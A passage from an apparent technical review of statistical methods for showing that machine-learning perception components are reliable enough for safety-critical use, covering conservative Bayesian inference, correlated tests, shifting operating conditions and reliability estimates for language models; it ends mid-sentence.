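The weights also depend on the network that compresses the frames and on the density estimator fitted to its output. Dong and colleagues treat this estimator as an ordinary data-driven model and refer to other work for two of the claims about it. An assessor using the branch would have to support those claims, including with evidence that the compression keeps whatever makes an image difficult. If the network removed the visible effects of silt, clear and murky views would get similar weights even if one were much more common than the other.

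For the published vehicle, the branch also needs the side-claim that simulated images are an adequate substitute for real ones. The University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which produced the template, set out to demonstrate its method on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon, but underwater trials in a physical tank were still only planned in the 2022 article. The team collected training images in a larger simulated pool than the tank it used for testing, so that the detector would not simply learn the tank. This tests whether the detector works in a new scene, but not whether it still works when simulated water is replaced by real water.

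Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its realism can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and at least some real-world testing validates it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a simulated sensor may not match the resolution or real-time performance of the real one. An easy first check would be to photograph the same six objects in a real tank and compare the detector's errors there with its errors on matching simulated views.

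### Functions and properties without an argument

In the template, the claims about detection timing, localisation and tracking have nothing supporting them, and security and interpretability share a single undeveloped sub-case. Dong and colleagues expect the same approach to work for the first three, by defining a reliability measure for each and estimating it from statistical tests.

For detection timing, the measure could be the chance that the detector fails to report an object within a set number of frames, which would depend partly on the vehicle's speed. If an object comes into view at 4 metres, and the vehicle moves at half a metre per second, needs 1 metre to stop and must stay 2 metres away, the detector has two seconds to report it. A missed object would count as a timing failure. The measure would not cover false alarms, because no object appears and there is no input to count.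 Tracking would need a measure over a sequence of frames, such as the chance of losing an object before the vehicle has passed it.

Security does not fit this approach. The pmi averages over the inputs that the vehicle normally meets, whereas an attacker chooses inputs because the detector gets them wrong. A view that makes up one in a billion normal inputs adds almost nothing to the pmi, but an attacker can present it on every mission. Interpretability does not fit easily either, because it has no obvious failure rate. It may still help with other claims, for example by showing that the detector relies on the tank wall behind the docking cage to recognise the cage.

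### A second line for localisation

Zhao lists a wrong bounding box, the rectangle the detector draws around an object, as a basic event in the fault tree, separate from misclassification. Localisation would therefore need its own limit. If either error alone can cause the accident and the detector's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ has to be split equally between them, each gets 9 × 10⁻⁶. The team would therefore have to revisit the misclassification limit when adding one for localisation.

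Next, the argument needs a definition of failure. Engineers usually score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. The minimum IoU for counting a box as correct greatly affects the results. For the vehicle's normally trained detector, mean average precision on test images was 0.917 when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5, and 0.573 when it needed at least 0.75. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.911 to 0.337.

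IoU also ignores the direction of an error. If an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box that cuts off a fifth of it has an IoU of 0.8, and so does a box that contains the whole object and extends 25 pixels past it on one side. The smaller box could lead the planner to steer into the part of the object outside the box, while the larger one adds a margin. A safety case should use a measure of how much of the object lies outside the box or, better, of the resulting error in distance.

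The team would then need true boxes to compare with the predictions. Unlike classes, box positions have no gap between them, since an object can move by a single pixel. Small random noise doesn't move the object, so the original box can still serve as the true box for the noisy copies. But people who draw boxes disagree by a few pixels, so the definition of failure has to allow for that disagreement.

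The definition of an input would also have to change, because the planner uses the object's position throughout the approach, not just in the first frame, and errors in successive frames are related. One solution is to treat a whole approach as one input and count it as a failure if the position error ever exceeds the safe margin. The operational profile would then describe approaches, with their speeds, angles and distances, and the assessor would need a way to alter an entire video sequence realistically. Very little of the existing calculation beyond its overall plan would carry over.

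### Side-claims that depend on judgement

Measurements could replace some side-claims in the vehicle's branch. The camera engineer can record real noise, and annotators can check more labels. But no test can show that the hazard list is complete or that the tolerable risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. Recent footage can support the claim that next year's missions will resemble last year's, but someone still has to judge whether the water will stay as clear.

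The 97.5% confidence in the claim about the detector covers only the sampling of regions, not the remaining doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how assessors often deal with each remaining doubt until they judge that it no longer matters, and then keep the original confidence. The reported figure can therefore be the same whether those judgements were careful or careless.

One of these judgements concerns the statistical model. Bloomfield and colleagues' table of possible objections to a learned sensor includes the lack of validated models for inferring its reliability. They offer only more sophisticated models and further research as remedies. A team that uses the robustness method today has to persuade the reviewer that the model suits its vehicle, and the mismatches between estimated pmi and test error make that harder.

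Judgements are easier to challenge when the case records the possible objections, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a mission log showing five dangerous mislabellings in 1,000 encounters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the discovery that all the footage dates from summer. The pmi could still be below the bound in winter, but the case would no longer support that claim.

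Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at two workshops in 2020. They also suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. For the underwater vehicle, the operator could state, along with the judgement about the site, the water clarity and season it assumes, the footage it is based on, and the readings that would make the operator withdraw it. A reviewer could then check those readings before each mission.

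## Combining prior evidence with operational testing

An assessor who distrusts the robustness calculation can test the detector directly on labelled encounters from the vehicle's real use, but this takes a great many encounters. Bayesian methods can reduce that number by using what the assessor knew about the detector before testing, as long as that knowledge is sound.

### Testing alone

If the detector fails with probability p and encounters are independent, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n encounters right in a row. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse at 95% confidence, the assessor chooses n so that such a detector would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

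$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For the underwater vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which came from the invented allocation of the tolerable risk, n is about 166,000 encounters. At 50 encounters per mission, that is about 3,300 missions, or nine years at one mission a day. One dangerous mistake during testing raises the required total to about 264,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 350,000.

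The 95% in this calculation means that a detector that falls short of the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this detector meets the target. To get that probability, the assessor needs a prior belief and Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the two approaches require almost the same number of tests, so people often confuse them.

### Where testing runs out

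Two papers from 1993, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, explain that some safety-critical software has to be so reliable that nobody could run it for long enough to show that it is. A common target for critical aircraft functions is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300 years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

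Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher, its maker would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Showing that the rate is a hundred times lower would take 27.5 billion such miles.

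Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisited the RAND figures. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Fortune ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", November 2026). That is almost exactly the mileage RAND calculated for showing that a car matches human drivers, but the calculation applies only if there were no fatal accidents in those miles and the car stayed the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) states the second condition explicitly, requiring that the testing use the same version of the software as the claim. Companies update their cars constantly, so the mileage behind any one version is much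 smaller.

More common events are easier to measure. Waymo's own analysis of those miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Developers also track disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the car, but these are a poor proxy for accidents. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a better automated driver can make the human less alert and less ready to intervene. Disengagements could then fall because drivers fail to take over when they should.

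### A worst-case starting belief

Bayes' rule requires a complete starting belief, which assigns a probability to every possible range of the failure probability, and nobody can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore starts from only what an assessor can defend. When Zhao and colleagues apply it to road testing, they start from the single belief that, with probability θ, the failure probability is at most ε. Here ε is the engineering goal, which is stricter than the bound p that the assessor wants to claim, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the developers have met that goal.

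Infinitely many complete beliefs agree with that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident in p after n tests without a failure:

1. The share θ of the belief lies somewhere between zero and ε. A clean run favours low failure probabilities, so the least favourable place for this share is the top of the range, at ε.
2. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst case puts none there. It puts all of it just above p, where the detector misses the target but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway.
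3. Bayes' rule then weighs the two points by how well each predicts the clean run.

The result is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting the confidence to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

For the detector's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the number of failure-free encounters is:

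| Engineering goal ε | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 44,000 | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 83,000 | 327,000 | 571,000 |
| 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 747,000 | 2.9 million | 5.1 million |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | never | never | never |

An assessor who is 90% confident in a goal of 10⁻⁶ needs about a quarter of the 166,000 encounters that testing alone requires. An assessor who is 50% confident needs slightly more than 166,000, and the break-even point is about 53%. Road testing follows the same pattern. With a goal a hundred times better than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues find that showing a vehicle matches those drivers takes 69 million fatality-free miles when θ is 0.9 and 476 million when it is 0.1, compared with RAND's 275 million.

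In the last row, ε equals p, so the two points in the worst-case belief are practically the same failure probability. Testing cannot distinguish between them, so the confidence stays at θ however long testing continues. If the assessor claims a bound tighter than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because all of the probability θ might lie between that bound and ε.

The saving in the first row is large because the assessor starts with most of the confidence she needs. A θ of 0.9 gives her odds of 9 to 1, and the tests only have to raise them to 19 to 1. With a θ of 0.95, she would need no tests. A reviewer should therefore examine the evidence for θ at least as closely as the test log.

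### Conservative about what?

The worst-case belief also depends on the claim. Suppose θ is 0.5, ε is 10⁻⁶, and the detector has passed 100,000 encounters. The formula above gives 85% confidence in the limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. If another assessor wants the highest possible average failure probability instead, the worst case puts the half of the belief not covered by θ at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, where a failure is still fairly likely but a run without failures is not too surprising. If she then used this belief to calculate her confidence in the limit, she would get 100%, because both of its points lie below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues warn that mistakes of this kind always give results that are too optimistic.

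An operator may care less about a bound on the failure probability than about getting through the next season without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. They compare this with the result from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure, or an 82% chance for the next 1,000. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the failure probability, and assume the worst within each range. Supporting the same claims then takes between 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands. Both calculations use the same three probabilities, so the roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform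 prior spreads probability within each range.

### Where θ and ε could come from

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues proposed deriving ε from formal verification of a network's robustness. In a simplified case where the possible inputs are points on a line, a verification tool proves that the network gives the same answer throughout a small interval around each training input. If inputs in use are spread evenly along the line, the share of the line outside all these intervals is the probability that the next input is unverified. This probability is ε, because the assessor counts every unverified input as a failure.

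The bound could still be wrong because the verification tool may have a bug or the true label may change inside an interval. The framework assigns a probability of 1 − θ to these possibilities, which produces the kind of statement that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Since the proof does not show that the network's answer is right, the assessor should also exclude any interval around a training input that the network mislabels.

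For the underwater vehicle, reaching an ε of 10⁻⁶ this way would require the proven regions to cover all but a millionth of use. Covering 99.9% would be remarkable for an image network, but it gives an ε of 10⁻³, and with that ε no amount of failure-free testing can support a limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The framework's other idea is to split the failure probability into three parts and ask which stage of development controls each:

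- The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because some inputs have no single right label. Choices about the task and the data determine it.
- The approximation error is the extra error of the best network that the chosen architecture allows.
- The estimation error is the further gap between that best network and the one that training actually produced.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that good development should aim to reduce the last two to zero, much as developers of simple conventional software aim for a program with no faults. An assessor might then have some confidence that only the Bayes error remains. For an underwater camera, the Bayes error alone may exceed the limit. If experts looking at the images disagree about more than one encounter in 55,000, no network that uses only the camera can meet the limit.

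Zhao and colleagues say that justifying θ rigorously is an open challenge. They suggest using statistics on how often verification tools go wrong and structured methods for eliciting expert judgement, but concede that most other development activities are hard to link to a failure probability. They argue that the problem is not peculiar to their framework, because every decision based on a safety case involves judging confidence, explicitly or implicitly. That is fair, but a θ of 0.9 can still be a guess, and here it reduces the number of tests required by about 120,000.

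The road-testing paper offers a more promising source for θ. Many driverless cars include a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means and look up how often similar ones later proved faulty. This evidence supports a belief about the whole vehicle, but not a claim about the classifier alone.

Current test results also limit what anyone can believe about a detector's reliability. Dong and colleagues give test errors for seven classifiers, the lowest of which is 0.79%. A classifier with that error rate has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of completing even 1,000 encounters without a mistake. The vehicle needs a far better detector, or a definition of "dangerous mistake" that excludes nearly all of the classifier's errors, before 44,000 encounters without a dangerous mistake become realistic.

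### After a failure

A learned component will probably fail at some point during testing, and a failure changes the worst case. The share θ usually moves from ε to the lowest failure probability that the assessor considers possible, because a failure is least likely at that value. This lower bound has no effect until a failure occurs, but then it has a large one.

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁶ and a floor of 2 × 10⁻⁹, a single dangerous mistake raises the number of encounters needed from 44,000 to about 547,000. A floor a thousand times lower raises it to about 931,000. With a floor of zero, no number is enough, because an assessor who thinks a good detector might be perfect has to treat any mistake as proof that this one isn't good. Salako and Muhammad find the same effect for claims about future demands. If the starting belief only divides the failure probability into two ranges, one failure permanently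 reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. An assessor who expects failures therefore needs evidence for a floor before testing starts.

Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Developers rarely have that option after a catastrophic failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, observe that a team normally redesigns a robot after such a failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete. The remaining data therefore contain no catastrophic failures, and ordinary Bayesian estimates from them tend to be very optimistic.

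A redesign raises the further question of how much the old version's record is worth. In their road-testing paper, Zhao and colleagues add a second judgement, φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. They start from an old version with 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough to support the claim:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
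|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed when it had no test record. The old version started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the new one has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old. If developers can defend a θ for the new version directly, they may do better to start over. The table also shows that a team that retrains its network loses much of the value of its test record unless it is nearly certain that the new network is no worse.

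### Tests that pass together

All these calculations assume that encounters are independent. The 2020 framework reported that dependence was believed to have a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but called for further study. Its lead author, Xingyu Zhao, then studied the question with Kizito Salako of City, University of London, and they found that the effect can be enormous.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns: the failure probability x, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes both cluster. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 has about a 99.99% chance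 of passing every test, however many are run.

An assessor who gives even a small probability to such clustering cannot dismiss this explanation for a clean run. In one of their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to successes and failures clustering and another 5% to their tending to alternate. As the clean run lengthens, confidence at first rises almost as it would for independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. The possibility of alternation makes no visible difference.

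Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the result to assessors who can defend only a θ and an ε. Their worst case for a clean run gives the following confidence in the detector's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, with θ at 0.9 and ε at 10⁻⁶:

| Failure-free encounters | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.2% |
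| 100,000 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| 300,000 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| 1 million | >99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 3 million | >99.9% | 81.8% | 47.3% |

With a 1% doubt, the assessor needs only about 8,600 extra encounters to reach 95% confidence, but with a 5% doubt she never reaches it, because her confidence peaks at about 93.6%. Tighter claims are even more sensitive to doubt. In one example by Salako and Zhao, 100,000 failure-free tests support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the tests are certain to be independent. With a 0.35% doubt about their independence, the bound rises to about 0.1.

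More successes can reasonably lower an assessor's confidence, because a long run without failures may mean that the test is faulty. Even a detector that meets its goal of 10⁻⁶ would probably have made a mistake in three million encounters. If none is recorded, the assessor should begin to suspect the test. The encounters may all have been easy, for example, or the oracle, which is whatever decides the correct label, may miss errors. She can check the oracle by slipping in images that the detector is known to mislabel and seeing whether the log records them as failures.

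If software might contain no faults at all, the guaranteed confidence levels off instead of declining, because a fault-free program would pass any number of tests. This helps with simple shutdown software in a nuclear plant but not with an image classifier, which cannot credibly be fault-free. Surprisingly, a few isolated failures can help a classifier in the long run, because they rule out the extreme case in which every test has the same result as the first. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach certainty, provided that the initial doubt about independence was modest.

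Counting only the first frame of each object removes the most obvious source of clustering in the underwater vehicle's tests, but some clustering remains because all objects on one mission share the same water, light and lens. Treating a whole mission as one test would be safer but would leave about a fiftieth as many tests.

### What the log leaves out

A test log may record that the detector failed without recording how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by intervening when it should not or by staying passive when it should act. Telling the two apart can take a lot of work, because if the monitor brakes and no accident follows, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

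Recording only the total number of failures, and not their types, makes no difference until the first failure, but can then greatly affect how much further testing seems necessary. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who is 90% confident in a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and whose monitor has made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before its first error. If the analysis takes the type of failure into account, the monitor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to recover 95% confidence in the bound. An analysis of the total alone gives a number a thousand times smaller, which is too optimistic even though both analyses use conservative Bayesian inference.

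When the log records the type of error, the worst case can be one in which a monitor that meets its goal almost never makes the observed type, and nearly all of its few errors are of the other type. The observed error is then strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet its goal. When the log records only the total number of errors, an error of either type counts the same, so the evidence against the monitor looks weaker.

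The size of the effect depends on how close the claim is to the engineering goal. Suppose that the underwater vehicle's detector has two types of dangerous error, each with a floor of 10⁻⁹, and that θ and ε are 0.9 and 10⁻⁶ as before. The formulas by Salako and Muhammad give these totals for 95% confidence:

| Claimed bound | No failures | One failure, type not recorded | One failure, type recorded |
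|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 44,000 | 547,000 | 620,000 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 million | 8.4 million | 78 million |

At the vehicle's actual limit, the requirement calculated from the poorer log is about 12% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty about θ. For a claim just above the goal, it is too low by a factor of nine. If the assessor can justify a floor for the total but not for each type, the outcome is worse than in either row. After a single failure whose type is recorded, she has no guaranteed confidence in any bound, however many successes follow.

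Salako and Muhammad also offer a safe way to use an incomplete log. The assessor calculates her confidence for every possible split of the recorded failures between the types, and reports the lowest value. With two failures, there are three splits to check. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding before testing which types of error matter, and saving enough data to identify them later.

### One average for many conditions

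A single failure probability leaves out more than the type of failure. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) objects to treating a driverless car as a black box with one unknown probability of an accident per mile, and compares this approach with a "white-box" model that distinguishes the car's operating modes. The black-box results, including those from conservative Bayesian inference, were not always more cautious than the white-box results.

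Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but not the conclusion that the method itself is at fault. They reply that its guarantee holds only for a given statistical model and given evidence, and that a conservative analysis that included the operating modes would have been the more cautious one. Their reply is mathematically correct, but Popov's warning still applies for someone reviewing a safety case, because labelling a result "conservative" does not show what the model left out.

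An average over all conditions can hide a high rate of dangerous mistakes in one of them. Suppose the underwater vehicle completes 44,000 encounters without a dangerous mistake, nine-tenths of them in clear water. The other 4,400, in murky water, support an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,500 on the rate of dangerous mistakes there. At a site where half the encounters are in murky water, those encounters alone could then contribute 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous mistakes per encounter overall, about 19 times the limit that the pooled record appeared to meet.

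## Handling varied and uncertain operating conditions

A pooled failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test record, even if the detector never changes. In their 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues call changes in that mix a major challenge for every argument that relies on field experience. The operator of the underwater vehicle could have foreseen the problem at the murky site by keeping separate counts for clear and murky water.

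### A bound that expires without a failure

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how much a change in usage can alter a bound on the probability of failure. The intended application was nuclear shutdown systems, which respond to several classes of plant fault, but the result also applies to changes in conditions such as weather or water clarity.

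Suppose a system passes nᵢ tests in condition i without a failure, and that condition makes up a share pᵢ of use. At 95% confidence, the clean record allows failure probabilities qᵢ for which the sum of nᵢqᵢ is at most ln 20, or about 3. In the worst case, all of this allowance goes to the condition with the most use per test. The upper bound on the overall failure probability is then approximately

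$$q_{\text{upper}} \approx 3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

If each condition is as common in the tests as in use, the ratio is the same for every condition and the formula reduces to 3 divided by the total number of tests.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which supports an upper bound of 0.001 on its failure rate. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of use and received six of the tests. Six passed tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% in that class, but this has little effect on the overall bound while the class is rare. If the class's share of use rises to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040, forty times as high, even though no test has failed.

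The remedy requires fairly few extra tests if the testers apply it in advance. Adding 300 tests in the rarest class keeps the bound below about 0.0023 whichever class grows by ten percentage points, and adding 300 in every class keeps it at 0.001.

To support the underwater vehicle's limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, a test plan that matches one site exactly needs about 166,000 failure-free encounters. A plan with 150,000 in clear water and 83,000 in murky water would support the same limit at any site where 10% to 50% of encounters are in murky water. This plan requires 40% more testing, but the claim would still hold after most moves to a new site.

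### A separate record for each situation

A test plan covers only the mix of conditions that engineers expect, so the records also need updating in service. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to do this for perception components. Engineers start from the operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed to handle. They choose a few of its dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and treat each combination of values as a situation, so three yes-or-no dimensions give eight situations. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation.

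The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs on a real vehicle but controls nothing. For each situation, a program counts the successes r and the failures s, and converts them into three numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

These quantities come from subjective logic, a calculus that some assessors also apply to whole assurance arguments. Uncertainty depends only on the number of results, falling from 1 before the first result to 0.083 after 22. By default, the estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, or (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives the same estimate. The program then weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs and adds up the weighted estimates.

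Sometimes the vehicle's situation cannot be identified with certainty. If the sensor data indicate an 80% probability of fog and a 20% probability of clear air, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air.

This rule is simple, but it ignores the evidence a miss provides about whether there was fog. Suppose the detector misses 75% of people in fog and 35% in clear air. Half of the images get an 80% probability of fog and the other half get 20%, and these probabilities are accurate. The recorded miss rates then settle at 62% for fog and 48% for clear air, however much data the vehicle collects. A full Bayesian update would treat each miss as further evidence of fog, and could recover the true rates.

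Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. The vehicle's situation was always known in this simulation, so it did not test the rule for dividing evidence among situations.

### A pedestrian detector in fog

For a more realistic test, they trained YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images. YOLOv12 is a later model from the same family as the underwater vehicle's detector. They then measured YOLOv12's recall, the share of people in the validation images that it found.

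| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so the detector could have missed all of them without noticeably changing the pooled recall. If the 22 results are independent, recall in these conditions is probably between 0.10 and 0.44, well below the figure for clear days. The results may not be independent, since several of the people could be in the same photograph.

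All of these miss rates are far above typical safety targets. Even on clear days the detector misses 35% of people, about 19,000 times the underwater vehicle's limit for dangerous mistakes, though the two figures are not directly comparable because many of the missed people may be distant or half hidden. A safety claim would have to count only the dangerous misses. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more critical, but they count all misses equally.

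Pooling all the results gives the same overall recall as combining the estimates for each situation, but the combined estimate has about 21 times as much stated uncertainty. Its 95% interval is roughly ±2.8 percentage points instead of ±0.6. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled figure can be overconfident, which is true if conditions change or if people in the same image tend to be missed together. But if the results are an independent sample of future use, the pooled interval is correct, and ordinary statistics gives almost the same interval after dividing the data into situations. Most of the 21-fold difference then comes from the way subjective logic combines uncertain quantities.

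Separate records are most useful when the mix changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that a car meets people only on clear days or in fog at dawn or dusk:

| Share of people met in fog | Overall recall | Approximate 95% range | Missed per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.646 | 0.63 to 0.66 | 354 |
| 20% | 0.570 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 430 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 550 |

If fog has a weight of 1%, the poor evidence about fog has almost no effect on the range. At 20%, it causes most of the range's width, so the operator should collect more foggy images before the foggy season starts. The weights must be shares of people met, not of hours driven, because fewer people may be out in fog.

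Wrong condition labels can undo this benefit. If 1% of the clear-day results are mislabeled as fog, the estimated recall in fog rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues ran a similar test and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce falsely precise results. But according to the formula, when a situation has only 22 results, the errors can both blur the differences and produce false precision.

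The default estimate also needs a lot of data to demonstrate safety-critical failure rates, because it adds one imaginary failure to every situation. If all encounters are pooled, about 55,600 without a dangerous mistake bring the estimated failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but dividing them into eight situations raises the number needed to about 444,000. Ten dimensions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data.

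Herd and colleagues name two further limits. The method never discounts old results, so a record can stay reassuring after performance has declined. It also assumes the list of situations is complete and does not flag conditions nobody thought to include.

### Borrowing evidence between related tasks

When many situations have little data, an assessor can use data from related situations to help assess each one. HIP-LLM ("hierarchical imprecise probability"), a method for language models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, does this at three levels: types of task, domains such as coding, and the whole model.

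Each type of task has its own success rate, but the method treats all the rates in a domain as draws from one distribution with an unknown mean and spread. If the observed rates are similar, a type with few results is pulled towards the others, while a type with many results mostly keeps its own estimate. The overall success probability is

$$p = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\, \theta_{ij},$$

where Wᵢ is the share of use in domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is the share of task type j within that domain, and θᵢⱼ is its success rate. The chance of completing n tasks in a row is pⁿ. A model that succeeds on 87% of tasks has only about a 25% chance of completing ten in a row.

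The word "imprecise" refers to the starting beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. If the assessor's prior is worth α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, the estimated chance of heads is

$$\frac{3+\alpha}{10+\alpha+\beta}.$$

An assessor who can say only that α and β each lie between 1 and 3 gets a range of 0.29 to 0.43. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give 0.31 to 0.38 for the same example, which leaves out the most extreme combinations of α and β. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range shrinks to about 0.300 to 0.302. Like the intervals for the three voting language models, this range doesn't include sampling error. HIP-LLM includes it by calculating a full probability distribution for each admissible prior and reporting the envelope around these distributions.

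Translating a belief into such ranges takes care. In another example, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9. For a prior with mean a/(a + b), the article suggests letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. Those ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives a mean of only 0.67.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of the yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of the exam-style ones. Its expected success rate in reading therefore falls from 0.87 to 0.59 when the share of exam-style questions rises from 10% to 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the rate only from 0.89 to 0.85. A buyer who doesn't yet know the mix of tasks has a good reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

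The published overall ranking is less dependable. It puts GPT-4o second, with a success probability of at least 0.80. But multiplying the measured accuracies by the stated usage weights gives GPT-4o about 0.68, the lowest of the four models. The other three come out between 0.80 and 0.81.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 0.586, HIP-LLM did not show a clear advantage over simpler methods. With small samples, HIP-LLM and three simpler Bayesian models all gave 90% intervals that contained the true rate, and the HIP-LLM intervals were only slightly wider. With large samples, two of the three ranges printed for HIP-LLM's median lie entirely outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the table must contain an error.

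### When the usage mix is itself uncertain

HIP-LLM accepts a probability distribution for each usage weight, but the tests on real models used fixed weights proportional to dataset size. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain a range for each weight from a short usage log, using the same idea as the coin example but with many categories instead of two.

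Suppose a car's log contains 40 encounters with pedestrians, two of them in fog. The assessor's prior belief is worth ten encounters and puts the share of fog anywhere between 1% and 30%. The estimated share is then between

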